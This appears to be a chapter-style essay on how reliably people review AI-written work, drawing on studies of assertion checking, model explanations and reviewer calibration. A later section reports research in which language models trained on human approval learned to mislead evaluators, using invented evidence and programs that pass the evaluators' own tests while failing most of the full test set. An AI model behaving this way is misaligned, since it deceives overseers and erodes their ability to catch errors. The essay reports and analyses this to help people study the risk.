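### Programmers judging assertions

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on confidence in checking. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether something is true of a program's output and stops the program with an error if it isn't. Some researchers have proposed that people who use AI to write code should review short assertions about what the code does instead of reading all of it. This will only work if people can tell a correct assertion from a faulty one.

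All 86 participants knew the programming language Python, and two-thirds were professional developers. Each worked through ten items in an online survey. An item showed a short function (a piece of code that does one job), a description of what it should do, and an assertion that a language model had written. Participants had to assume that the function worked, judge whether the assertion was correct, and rate their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct assertion and one faulty one. They counted an assertion as correct if it never raised an error when the function gave the right output.

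The programmers recognized 73.9% of the correct assertions but also accepted 51% of the faulty ones. Their average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 whether the assertion was correct or faulty and whether they judged it rightly or wrongly, so programmers who accepted a faulty assertion were about as sure as those who caught it. Their confidence would therefore have been almost no help in deciding which of their verdicts to recheck.

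The difference between 73.9% and 49.0% partly reflects a tendency to say yes. The programmers accepted about 62% of the assertions, although only half were correct. By a rough calculation, they would have judged about 62% of each kind correctly if they had been just as good at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones but had not leaned towards acceptance. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be inclined to accept what an AI writes, or that showing a statement is wrong may take more mental effort than confirming it is right. The experiment included no assertions written by people, so it can't show whether the programmers were especially trusting of AI.

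### A fault that nearly everyone accepted

The largest difference was for a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the values that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. For example, given the lists 5, 3, 2, 8 and 3, 2, it returns 2, 3. Of the programmers who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognized it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the faulty one recognized it as faulty.

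The faulty assertion goes through the first list and keeps each value that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's answer. It then sorts the kept values and checks that they match the answer. This sounds right, and "exactly once" seems to deal with repeats.

Suppose the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4. The function correctly returns a single 1. The assertion keeps the first 1 in the first list because it is also in the second list and appears once in the answer, then keeps the second 1 for the same reason. The result is 1, 1, which doesn't match the answer, so the assertion raises an error. This happens because it checks for repeats in the answer instead of in the first list.

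Neither of the two examples in the function's description has a repeated number in the first list. A programmer who tried the faulty assertion on both would have seen it pass. To find the fault, she had to think of a case the description didn't mention.

Kaufman and colleagues give results for five functions: the three with the largest differences between the two assertions and the two with the smallest. The table shows how often programmers accepted each assertion.

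| What the function deals with | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the faulty assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Values common to two lists | 92% | 90% |
| Numbers that are close together | 77% | 82% |
| Matching brackets | 18% | 18% |
| A test for whole numbers | 82% | 25% |
| Choosing a number from a range | 61% | 40% |

For the first three functions, the programmers accepted the faulty assertion about as often as the correct one. They seem to have judged these assertions by something that both versions shared. For the matching-brackets function, this made them reject both versions nearly every time, so they did very well on the faulty assertion and very badly on the correct one. The exact percentages are not reliable, because each assertion received only about 14 answers on average and these functions are extreme cases.

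The faulty assertion about close numbers also fails only when a list contains the same number twice. But the faulty assertion about whole numbers left out a requirement in the description, so comparing the assertion with the description was enough to reveal the fault. The factory report's error about the volunteers is more like the fault with repeated numbers, because the reviewer could compare the conclusion with every figure in the report and find no mismatch.

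### Time, comments and experience

Programmers who wrongly accepted a faulty assertion took an average of 97.1 seconds, and those who caught the fault took 123.0. For correct assertions, the time hardly depended on the answer (103.4 seconds for those who accepted them and 108.4 for those who didn't).

The extra 26 seconds may have helped people find the fault, or people may have spent that time confirming a fault they already suspected. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so we can't assume that making reviewers spend longer would help them find more faults.

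Some items also had a comment, written by a language model, that explained the assertion in ordinary English. Even comments that matched the assertion exactly did not significantly improve accuracy, though the researchers had predicted that good comments would help. People took 11 to 20 seconds longer on items with a comment.

Vague comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, may have made readers more confident but less accurate. For example, one included the conditions that the returned values be in both lists and sorted, but omitted the condition that they be unique. Average confidence was 4.25 with vague comments and 3.99 with none (p = 0.005). Accuracy was 54.3% with vague comments and 62.7% with none, but that difference wasn't statistically significant; only the difference between vague and exact comments was (p = 0.037). The researchers didn't correct for multiple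 comparisons, so the rise in confidence is better established than the fall in accuracy.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that experience predicted accuracy, whether in programming generally, in Python, in writing assertions or in using language models. With 86 participants, they could have missed a modest effect. Even so, a manager can't assume that an experienced programmer's approval of an assertion is much safer than a beginner's.

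### Looking for a counterexample

The researchers then asked ten other programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for the five functions in the table. These programmers made 50 judgements and got 11 wrong. Seven of the 12 judgements that relied at least partly on intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition may not have caused the mistakes, since people may fall back on it when an assertion is hard to follow.

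One way to check an assertion is to look for a counterexample, such as a list with repeated numbers. The programmers used a counterexample in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be faulty. But in 14 of those 18, they were mostly confirming a suspicion they already had. They looked less often for counterexamples to assertions that seemed right. One programmer, who had judged an assertion by intuition, said, "I can't think of how I'm not right."

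A reviewer who says this about the factory report may have tried several ways to prove it wrong, or none. Her manager could ask which conclusions she tried to disprove and how, for example by looking for a reason these 12 plants might be safer than the other 28.

The experiment differed from ordinary reviewing. Half of the assertions were faulty, and reviewers who rarely meet faults might accept even more of them. The functions were short, and each assertion was a single statement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, wrote the assertions, and newer models may make fewer mistakes or ones that are harder to see. The researchers also designed the experiment to study comments, and decided to analyse the difference between correct and faulty assertions only after noticing how large it was. The result needs repeating on longer documents, but it is strong enough that nobody should treat a reviewer's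 confidence as proof that she would have noticed a fault.

### Claiming to be able to prove an answer

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, report what looks like an even larger failure of self-assessment. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. Each survey included four maths problems, from finding 20% of 150 to maximizing a profit under several constraints. In the last survey, 80.0% said they could prove their solution to the profit problem was correct, but only 11 of the 23 who answered it (47.8%) got it right.

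The comparison is weaker than it looks because people were supposed to answer the confidence questions only when they had used ChatGPT, whereas the accuracy figure covers everyone who gave an answer. The paper lists 22 people for the confidence questions on this problem, but no whole number of people out of 22 gives 80.0%. If the true figure was 12 out of 15, for example, all 11 correct answers could have come from those 15 people. Their accuracy would then be 73%, not far below 80%.

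The same survey provides better evidence that they were overconfident about the answer itself. In it, 93.8% thought their solution was correct, which fits 15 people out of 16. Even if all 11 correct answers came from those 16, only 69% of the group would have been right.

The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, all volunteers, and some people dropped out between surveys while others joined. Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group without AI and did no statistical tests. One of their tables gives the accuracy on the profit problem as 13.0% instead of 47.8%. Most importantly, they acknowledge that they never tested whether people could check a solution, for example by asking them to find the mistake in a wrong one.

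Confidence in being able to prove the answer to this problem rose from 66.7% in the first survey to 80.0% in the last, while accuracy stayed at about half. But when the last survey asked about complex problems in general, only 59.1% said they could check an answer. People may doubt their ability to check difficult work in general without doubting their ability to check the answer in front of them. The samples are too small to establish this, but when a reviewer speaks modestly about her limits, her manager should still ask how those limits affect the report she has just approved.

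### Software inspectors who estimated well

El Emam and colleagues got a much better result by asking for a different judgement. They had 30 professional software developers at the German company Bosch Telecom inspect code with planted defects. Each developer worked alone on one of three modules of 375 to 666 lines, using a checklist of 27 questions. Afterwards, the developers estimated what percentage of their module's defects they had found.

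An estimate of this kind implies a total. If a developer finds 15 defects and thinks this is 75% of them, she is estimating that there are 20 in all and that five remain. The researchers compared each implied total with the real one and calculated the relative error:

relative error = (estimated total − actual total) / actual total.

A negative error means that the developer underestimated the number of defects, and so overestimated how well she had done. The median error was zero, so the developers were not overconfident as a group. The middle half of the errors ran from −0.25 to +0.21.

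If every developer had found 60% of the defects, the middle half would have claimed to have found between about 50% and 80%. That is accurate enough to be useful for a question that takes a few seconds to answer, and far more accurate than one would expect from the programmers who judged assertions.

The error looks larger if we count only the remaining defects. The developer who found six and thought this was 80% of the defects would expect one or two more, but there would be four. A quarter of the developers were at least this overoptimistic. One developer was far too pessimistic, possibly because they usually wrote software for a different platform. Experience with the programming language or the type of software was not significantly related to the error.

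Earlier evidence also suggests that people can estimate their own effectiveness. El Emam and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Selby that compared three ways of finding faults in programs. The percentage of faults people thought they had found correlated at 0.57 with the percentage they had actually found, and at 0.79 for those who read the code instead of running tests.

In studies like these, the number of faults people find can be a good cue to how much they have missed. When several people check the same program, whoever finds the most faults has found the largest share of them. The three Bosch modules had 10, 8 and 11 defects, so a developer who assumed that any module had about ten would have estimated the total fairly well. The results don't show that the developers would have recognized a module with 40 defects. A reviewer who normally sees reports with about 15 errors could be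 just as accurate on those and badly wrong about an unusually poor one.

This result is compatible with the one for assertions. A developer can know that she usually misses about four defects in ten without knowing which ones she missed. The Bosch estimates help a manager decide whether code needs another inspection, but not which lines to inspect. The programmers who judged assertions had to say how sure they were of each verdict, and knowing their average success rate would not have told them which verdicts were wrong.

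The question may also have helped. Asking a reviewer what percentage of the defects she has found prompts her to consider that she may have missed some, whereas she can answer "Does it check out?" without thinking about that. Nobody seems to have compared the two questions directly.

El Emam and colleagues also tested whether the estimates would lead to good decisions about reinspecting code. Bosch Telecom, like many companies, rarely reinspected. If the company was willing to tolerate many remaining defects, the estimates did no better than never reinspecting, because nearly all the code was acceptable. Under a strict standard, the estimates did much better than never reinspecting, but a rule of always reinspecting would also have done much better, because nearly all the code needs another inspection under that standard.

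In the experiment, the developers had nothing to gain by exaggerating. El Emam and colleagues warn that a team behind schedule might inflate its estimates to get the code passed. They suggest holding people accountable for their estimates, citing evidence that software cost estimates are more accurate when estimators are held accountable.

### Spreadsheets and second readers

Students checking a spreadsheet were worse at judging their own work. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 undergraduates in information systems inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. Alone, they found 63% of the errors, about five of the eight, and were overconfident about how well they had done. Students may be worse than professionals at judging their own checking, but the two experiments also differed in material and method,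 so comparing them doesn't establish this.

The groups found 83% of the errors, but meeting never led them to a new one. Each group only combined what its three members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had found alone. A manager could therefore collect reviewers' separate lists and skip the meeting, though a meeting might still help settle which of the reported errors are real.

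A colleague's list of errors can show a reviewer some that she missed, which her own list can't. If the two check separately, they can also use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose the factory reviewer finds six errors and a colleague finds five, with three on both lists. The colleague found half of the errors she found. If he also found half of all the errors, there are ten in total. Together they found eight, so about two remain.

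This calculation, which biologists use to estimate the size of animal populations, assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier for the other to find than the errors the first one missed. Panko's results suggest that this is often false. If each student had had a 63% chance of finding each error, independently of the others, groups of three would have found about 95% of the errors. They found 83%, probably because the students tended to miss the same ones. In the extreme case, two reviewers find the same six errors and neither can see the other four. Because their lists match, the calculation gives an estimate of six errors in total, with none left to find.

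The groups helped most with the types of error that were hardest to detect, so a second reader is still worth having. For the factory report, the second reader should know different things from the first. Two safety engineers might both catch a wrong accident figure but overlook the volunteers, whereas a statistician would probably ask about them.

### Predicting what somebody else will catch

An audit partner is responsible for the audit of a company's accounts but has to rely on checks by subordinates. In *Can Audit Partners Predict Subordinates' Ability to Detect Errors?*, Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008) asked partners to predict which members of an audit team would detect particular types of error. The team members were managers and the seniors who rank below them. The researchers compared these predictions with how many planted errors of each type managers and seniors had found in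 a set of audit documents.

The partners were better at predicting the detection of mechanical errors, which are fairly simple, than of conceptual errors, which are more complex. Messier and colleagues report that the partners' predictions of who would catch an error were no better for more important errors than for less important ones, or for more frequent errors than for less frequent ones.

The type of error matters because people in different positions catch different ones. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002), in *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review*, found that seniors added value to an audit team by detecting more of the mechanical errors. A partner who has often seen a senior catch wrong totals may have little idea whether the senior would question how they were calculated.

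The factory manager could make the same mistake. If the reviewer has always caught figures that don't add up, the manager has good reason to expect her to catch them again, but much less reason to expect her to ask how the inspectors chose the 12 plants. He should therefore ask her to estimate separately what percentage of the slips in figures and wording she found, and what percentage of the faults in the reasoning. If she says 90% for both, he can ask for an example of each from this report. If she found 12 slips and no faults in the reasoning, she may be basing both estimates on the slips.

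He should ask the reviewer how much she thinks she missed before she hears that the report is late or that the directors hope to publish it on Friday. He should also keep her estimates and compare them with any errors found later. Those errors will show only the minimum she missed, and he would have to plant errors to measure her false approval rate. But even a few errors found later would give her some of the feedback that checking doesn't provide.

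## Reviewing text written by a language model

Suppose a language model wrote the factory report from the inspectors' notes. The reviewer still has to decide whether the conclusion on page 31 follows from the inspections on page 12, but she can rely less on the quality of the writing to judge this.

When a person writes a report, muddled prose is often a sign of muddled thinking. An author who doesn't understand sampling may describe the sample vaguely or contradict himself. But a language model can write clear, confident prose even when its conclusion is wrong. Suppose that 20 of a report's 100 sections contain a serious fault, and that a human author writes 10 of those 20 badly, along with 8 of the 80 sound ones. A reviewer who concentrates on the 18 badly written sections will review half of the faulty ones. If a model writes the report and 19 of the 20 faulty sections are as clear as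 the sound ones, the same approach will lead her to only one faulty section.

A reviewer can ask the model to explain any conclusion and get a tidy explanation in seconds. The explanation will help her judge the conclusion only if explanations of wrong conclusions tend to be less convincing than explanations of right ones.

### Explaining right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on people who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't work out the answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

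Five groups of about 25 people took part. One group saw only the problem and the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw one more item: the full reasoning trace (the text the model generates before it answers), a summary of the trace, an explanation written afterwards of why the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall | Found the explanation helpful |
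|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 64.0% |
| Explanation of why the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 72.4% |

People who read an explanation supporting the answer accepted more of the right answers and slightly more of the wrong ones. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so by a rough calculation, a difference between two rates has to be about 14 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase in accepted right answers, from 60% to 74% or 75%, is about that large, but the differences for wrong answers are all smaller.

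Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who saw the full trace judged just as many answers correctly as people who saw those arguments, and people who saw the summary accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The researchers also say that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, but that share was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. A safer conclusion is that none of the explanations made people good at spotting wrong answers, since even people who read arguments on both sides accepted 47% of the wrong answers they saw.

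Participants said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes most often to the explanation written afterwards and least often to the actual reasoning trace. A different model had written the later explanation independently of that reasoning, so it contained no record of how the AI had reached its answer.

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6%, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace may be a useful warning, as muddled prose is from a human author. Reviewers will often not get this warning because, according to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the traces themselves.

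Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew how to solve a problem judged 80% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they couldn't solve it. These subgroups are small and people chose their own category, but the gap is much larger than any difference between the explanations. This suggests that a reviewer who can work out the conclusion needs an explanation less.

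### Longer explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how the wording of a language model's explanation affects readers' confidence in its answer. The researchers showed 301 American adults questions with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, from high-school to professional level, and others were trivia. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o.

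The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer. Participants never saw this probability. In an illustration from the paper, the model's confidence in an answer is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models normally produce and tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Even someone with a fair idea of how often such models are usually right could have overestimated their accuracy on these questions.

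That objection doesn't apply to the second experiment, in which the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence, so that an explanation began with an expression of doubt if the model was unsure, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and a reviewer usually can't tell whether "I am fairly sure" reflects a measurement of that confidence.

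These participants judged the AI's answers rather than their own understanding. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests that readers may also become more confident in their understanding, because they can't easily tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one. This fits the experiment in which users of an ordinary chatbot thought they had understood a lot but learned the least.

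Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, studied explanations written by a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems had reached their decisions, with and without the model's explanations. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust in the AI systems by 0.26 points. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. The researchers did not test what anyone had understood, so the higher ratings could reflect better understanding, an illusion of it, or both.

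*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people only an AI's predictions with showing them the same predictions plus explanations of varying persuasiveness. People who saw only the predictions followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Explanations led people to follow both more often, and increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. Decisions were no more accurate on average, although people took longer over them when the explanations were persuasive. A reviewer who spends an extra hour with an AI's explanations therefore hasn't necessarily checked the report more thoroughly.

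### When explanations help

Explanations helped in an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw only an AI's answer agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. With explanations by human experts, they rose less, to 68.3% and 36.2%.

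The results may differ from those for the engineering problems because the questions are of a different type. An LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Someone who has forgotten her physics can't do the same with an explanation of a physics problem. The reviewer of the factory report is closer to the LSAT reader's position if she has the inspectors' notes, and to the physics reader's if she has only the report. Even in the LSAT experiment, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

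Explanations can also help people predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be followed by one about a sports car. The human part of the study used 50 questions, each with seven follow-ups. People predicted more accurately when they could also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Language models used in place of the human participants also improved, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one.

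This doesn't conflict with the other experiments, because participants had to predict the model's answer whether or not they agreed with it. Suppose a model answers that a cheetah could outrun a car and explains that no land vehicle is faster than a cheetah. The explanation is false, but a reader can easily predict from it that the model will also say a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

A reviewer could find faults in the report by treating the AI's explanations as evidence about the AI rather than as arguments about the factories. If the AI's explanation is that 12 plants are enough because they are 30% of the company's 40, she learns that the AI relied on the sample's size and ignored how the inspectors chose it. She can then expect the same mistake wherever else the report relies on volunteers.

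### Training on human approval

Reviewers' mistakes can also affect what a model learns to write. Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters judge samples of a model's output, for example by choosing the better of two answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, and adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

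A language model's developers want correct answers, but the training rewards answers that raters would approve. If raters notice wrong totals but overlook biased samples, the training penalizes only the wrong totals. It can also reward a confident tone or an invented statistic that keeps raters from noticing a fault.

Suppose a model gives wrong answers to 50 of 100 questions, and raters would notice the fault in 30 of them. They approve the other 20, so their false approval rate is 40%. Training could change this in two ways:

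- It corrects 20 of the noticeable faults. Of the 30 wrong answers that remain, raters approve 20. Their false approval rate rises to 67%, although the model has improved and no additional wrong answers get through.
- It disguises those 20 faults without correcting them. The model still gives 50 wrong answers, and raters now approve 40. Their false approval rate is 80%, and twice as many wrong answers get through.

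To show that training has made a model more misleading, researchers need more than a higher false approval rate. They also need to compare the model's answers from before and after training on questions it got wrong both times.

### A test with time limits

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators didn't know whether they were judging the model before or after the training.

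The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other imitated chatbot users' general preferences. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

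| Task and source of reward | Time limit | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output, but the models were hardly more accurate. In the reading task with the reward based on similar answers, evaluators got 58.5% of their verdicts wrong after the training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

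The reviewers seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained model's output. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both versions, and in programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained models' wrong answers were harder to recognize. In the reading task, their arguments contained fewer contradictions and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed an evaluator's first test. As with the faulty assertion about repeated numbers, finding the fault required a case the reviewer hadn't thought to try.

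Wen and colleagues also recorded how confident evaluators were that the output was correct, on a scale of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. After the model's training, evaluators in the reading task approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. In the programming task, the increase was mainly in wrong answers approved with 75% confidence.

These ratings are hard to interpret because the researchers designed the payments to discourage evaluators from answering "unsure". In programming, an evaluator who said she was certain earned $9 for a correct verdict and $1 for a wrong one. If she said she was 75% confident, she earned $4 or $2, and if she answered "unsure", she earned $2. An evaluator who was guessing would earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by admitting that she didn't know. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities.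 The payment rule was the same before and after training, so it doesn't obviously explain the change, but we can't tell from the ratings how sure the evaluators really were.

### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found two serious problems in the reading task.

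The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also cut each story to a small fraction of its length, so the language model received only the beginning. When the critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the originals, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The language model therefore usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and could gain reward mainly by making its arguments more convincing.

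Chandna and colleagues also repeated the training with the reward based on general preferences. With the original code, their result was similar to that of the original experiment, where the reward increased but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full stories, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

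This failed replication covered only one of the three training set-ups. The critics also didn't ask people to evaluate the new model's answers, so they don't know whether evaluators would have approved more or fewer of its mistakes. They go too far when they blame the original result entirely on the missing text. When they shortened the stories again while keeping their other changes, the model learned little, and they didn't reproduce the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell. The newer model or the new instructions must therefore have mattered too.

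The original authors replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. Raters with little time can't read a long source to check every answer, so a reward model that isn't shown the story imitates a realistic kind of poor supervision. They added that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts. They also said they had neither instructed the models to deceive anyone nor directly rewarded deception.

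The reply is partly persuasive, since real raters do approve answers without checking the source. But a hurried rater can still look something up, unlike a reward model without the story. The reply is a weaker justification for withholding most of the story from the language model, since hurried raters don't prevent a model from reading its source. As the critics point out, the original paper didn't mention either choice, so its readers couldn't have known how far the training differed from what they would assume was standard.

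### What survives

The critics didn't dispute that evaluators approved more wrong answers after the training, so the human results still stand as measurements. For the reading task, they show what can happen when training rewards plausible arguments and has almost no way to reward true ones. They don't show that RLHF usually has this effect, and a better-designed experiment would probably produce an increase much smaller than 24 percentage points.

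The criticisms weaken the programming result less. The critics found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might have encouraged dense ones. But they did not repeat this training, and would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and evaluators then approved far fewer of the wrong answers, which supports the idea that the outcome depends on what the training rewards. Chandna and colleagues also accept the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

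This dispute doesn't affect the figures from before RLHF, when evaluators already approved 41% to 47% of wrong answers in the reading task and 30% of wrong programs. The models were small and are now old, and a current model would make fewer mistakes on such tasks. The experiments can't show whether the mistakes it still makes would be easier or harder to notice.

### Checking an AI-written report

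An explanation is most useful to the factory reviewer when it points her to something she can check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people used an AI system for fact-checking. They relied most on the evidence behind its verdicts, whether or not they also had explanations, and found explanations useful as signs of where the system might be unreliable. They were also much more likely to engage with the sources when the evidence was shown next to the verdict than when the sources were only linked, as is usual.

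Her manager could therefore have the inspectors' own words printed beside each conclusion, not just a page number. A person should copy them from the original notes, because a model can invent a quotation or pick one that leaves out the problem. The reviewer should also read the text around each passage, since the sentence saying that the plants volunteered may come just after the one the model chose.

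She could also write down what she thinks the notes show before she reads the AI's conclusion, and ask the AI for the best case against each main conclusion. The evidence that asking helps is weak, but asking takes little time, and she could easily confirm an objection such as "these plants volunteered". If the AI offers no good objection, that isn't a sign that none exists.

Asking the AI to redraft the report until she is satisfied has a risk similar to training on approval. If she objects only that a section is unconvincing, the AI may make it more persuasive without fixing the fault. She should say what is wrong, such as that the 12 plants were self-selected, and then check whether the new draft changes the conclusion or only the wording. A colleague who hasn't seen the earlier drafts could read the final one, because the remaining faults will tend to be ones she doesn't notice.

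## Deciding how much weight a sign-off deserves

How much the reviewer's signature should change her manager's confidence in the factory report depends on how likely the report was to be sound before she read it, how often she approves sound reports, and how often she approves faulty ones.

### What one approval adds

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 report sections, and 800 are correct. A reviewer accepts 73.9% of the correct sections and 51.0% of the faulty ones, the same rates as the programmers who judged assertions for Kaufman and Murali. She approves 591 correct sections and 102 faulty ones, so 85% of the sections she approves are correct. Each section already had an 80% chance of being correct before she read it, so her approval adds only five percentage points.

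The sum is quicker with odds:

odds after approval = odds before × (acceptance rate for correct work / false approval rate).

The odds that the section is correct start at 4 to 1. Multiplying by 73.9/51.0, or 1.45, gives 5.8 to 1, which is a probability of 85%. A sign-off from a better reviewer, who accepts 90% of correct sections and 10% of faulty ones, multiplies the starting odds by 9, giving 36 to 1, or 97%.

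The chance that an approved section is correct also depends on how many sections were correct before the review. If only half were, the first reviewer's approval would raise the chance from 50% to 59%. If 98% were, her approval would raise it only to 98.6%, so she would have contributed almost nothing. A manager who rarely finds problems in approved reports may therefore be crediting the reviewer for the author's accuracy.

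Her overall success rate is also misleading. She judges 69% of the 1,000 sections correctly, but someone who approved them all unread would be right about 80% of them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, make the same point about AI models that judge other models' answers. A judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are right, so Choi and colleagues focus on the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

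If the manager knows both rates, he can work backwards from her approvals to the quality of the work:

share correct = (share approved − false approval rate) / (acceptance rate for correct work − false approval rate).

She approved 69.3% of the sections, so the estimate is (0.693 − 0.510)/(0.739 − 0.510), or 80%. Because her two approval rates are so close, a small mistake about either can shift the estimate noticeably. If he thought her false approval rate was 55% instead of 51%, he would get 76%. The same four-point mistake about the better reviewer would change his estimate by only about one point.

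### What a second reviewer adds

A second approval is valuable if the second reviewer would have caught faults that the first missed. The table uses the same 1,000 sections, on the assumption that one reviewer wrongly rejecting a correct section doesn't make the other more likely to do so.

| Who approved the section | Correct sections approved (of 800) | Faulty sections approved (of 200) | Approved sections that are correct |
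|---|---|---|---|
| One weak reviewer | 591 | 102 | 85% |
| Two weak reviewers, independent misses | 437 | 52 | 89% |
| Two weak reviewers, identical misses | 437 | 102 | 81% |
| One better reviewer | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| Two better reviewers, independent misses | 648 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Two better reviewers, identical misses | 648 | 20 | 97% |

If two weak reviewers miss the same faults, approval from both is weaker evidence that a section is correct than approval from one. The second reviewer rejects some correct sections but none of the faulty ones that the first approved, so a larger share of the sections approved by both are faulty.

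Reviewers who never talk to each other can still miss the same faults, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose a reviewer has a 92% chance of approving each of 100 faulty sections and a 10% chance of approving each of another 100. The average false approval rate is 51%, but two reviewers will both approve about 86 of the 200 sections, compared with 52 if every section had a 51% chance of approval.

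### Why length matters

A sign-off on a whole report is correct only if the reviewer has found every error in it. Suppose the report contains five errors and the reviewer catches each with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that she finds all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%. With ten errors, the chance of finding them all is 3%. To have a 90% chance of finding all five, she would have to catch each one 98% of the time. If a second reviewer also catches each error with probability 0.7, independently of the first, the chance that they find all five between them is 62%.

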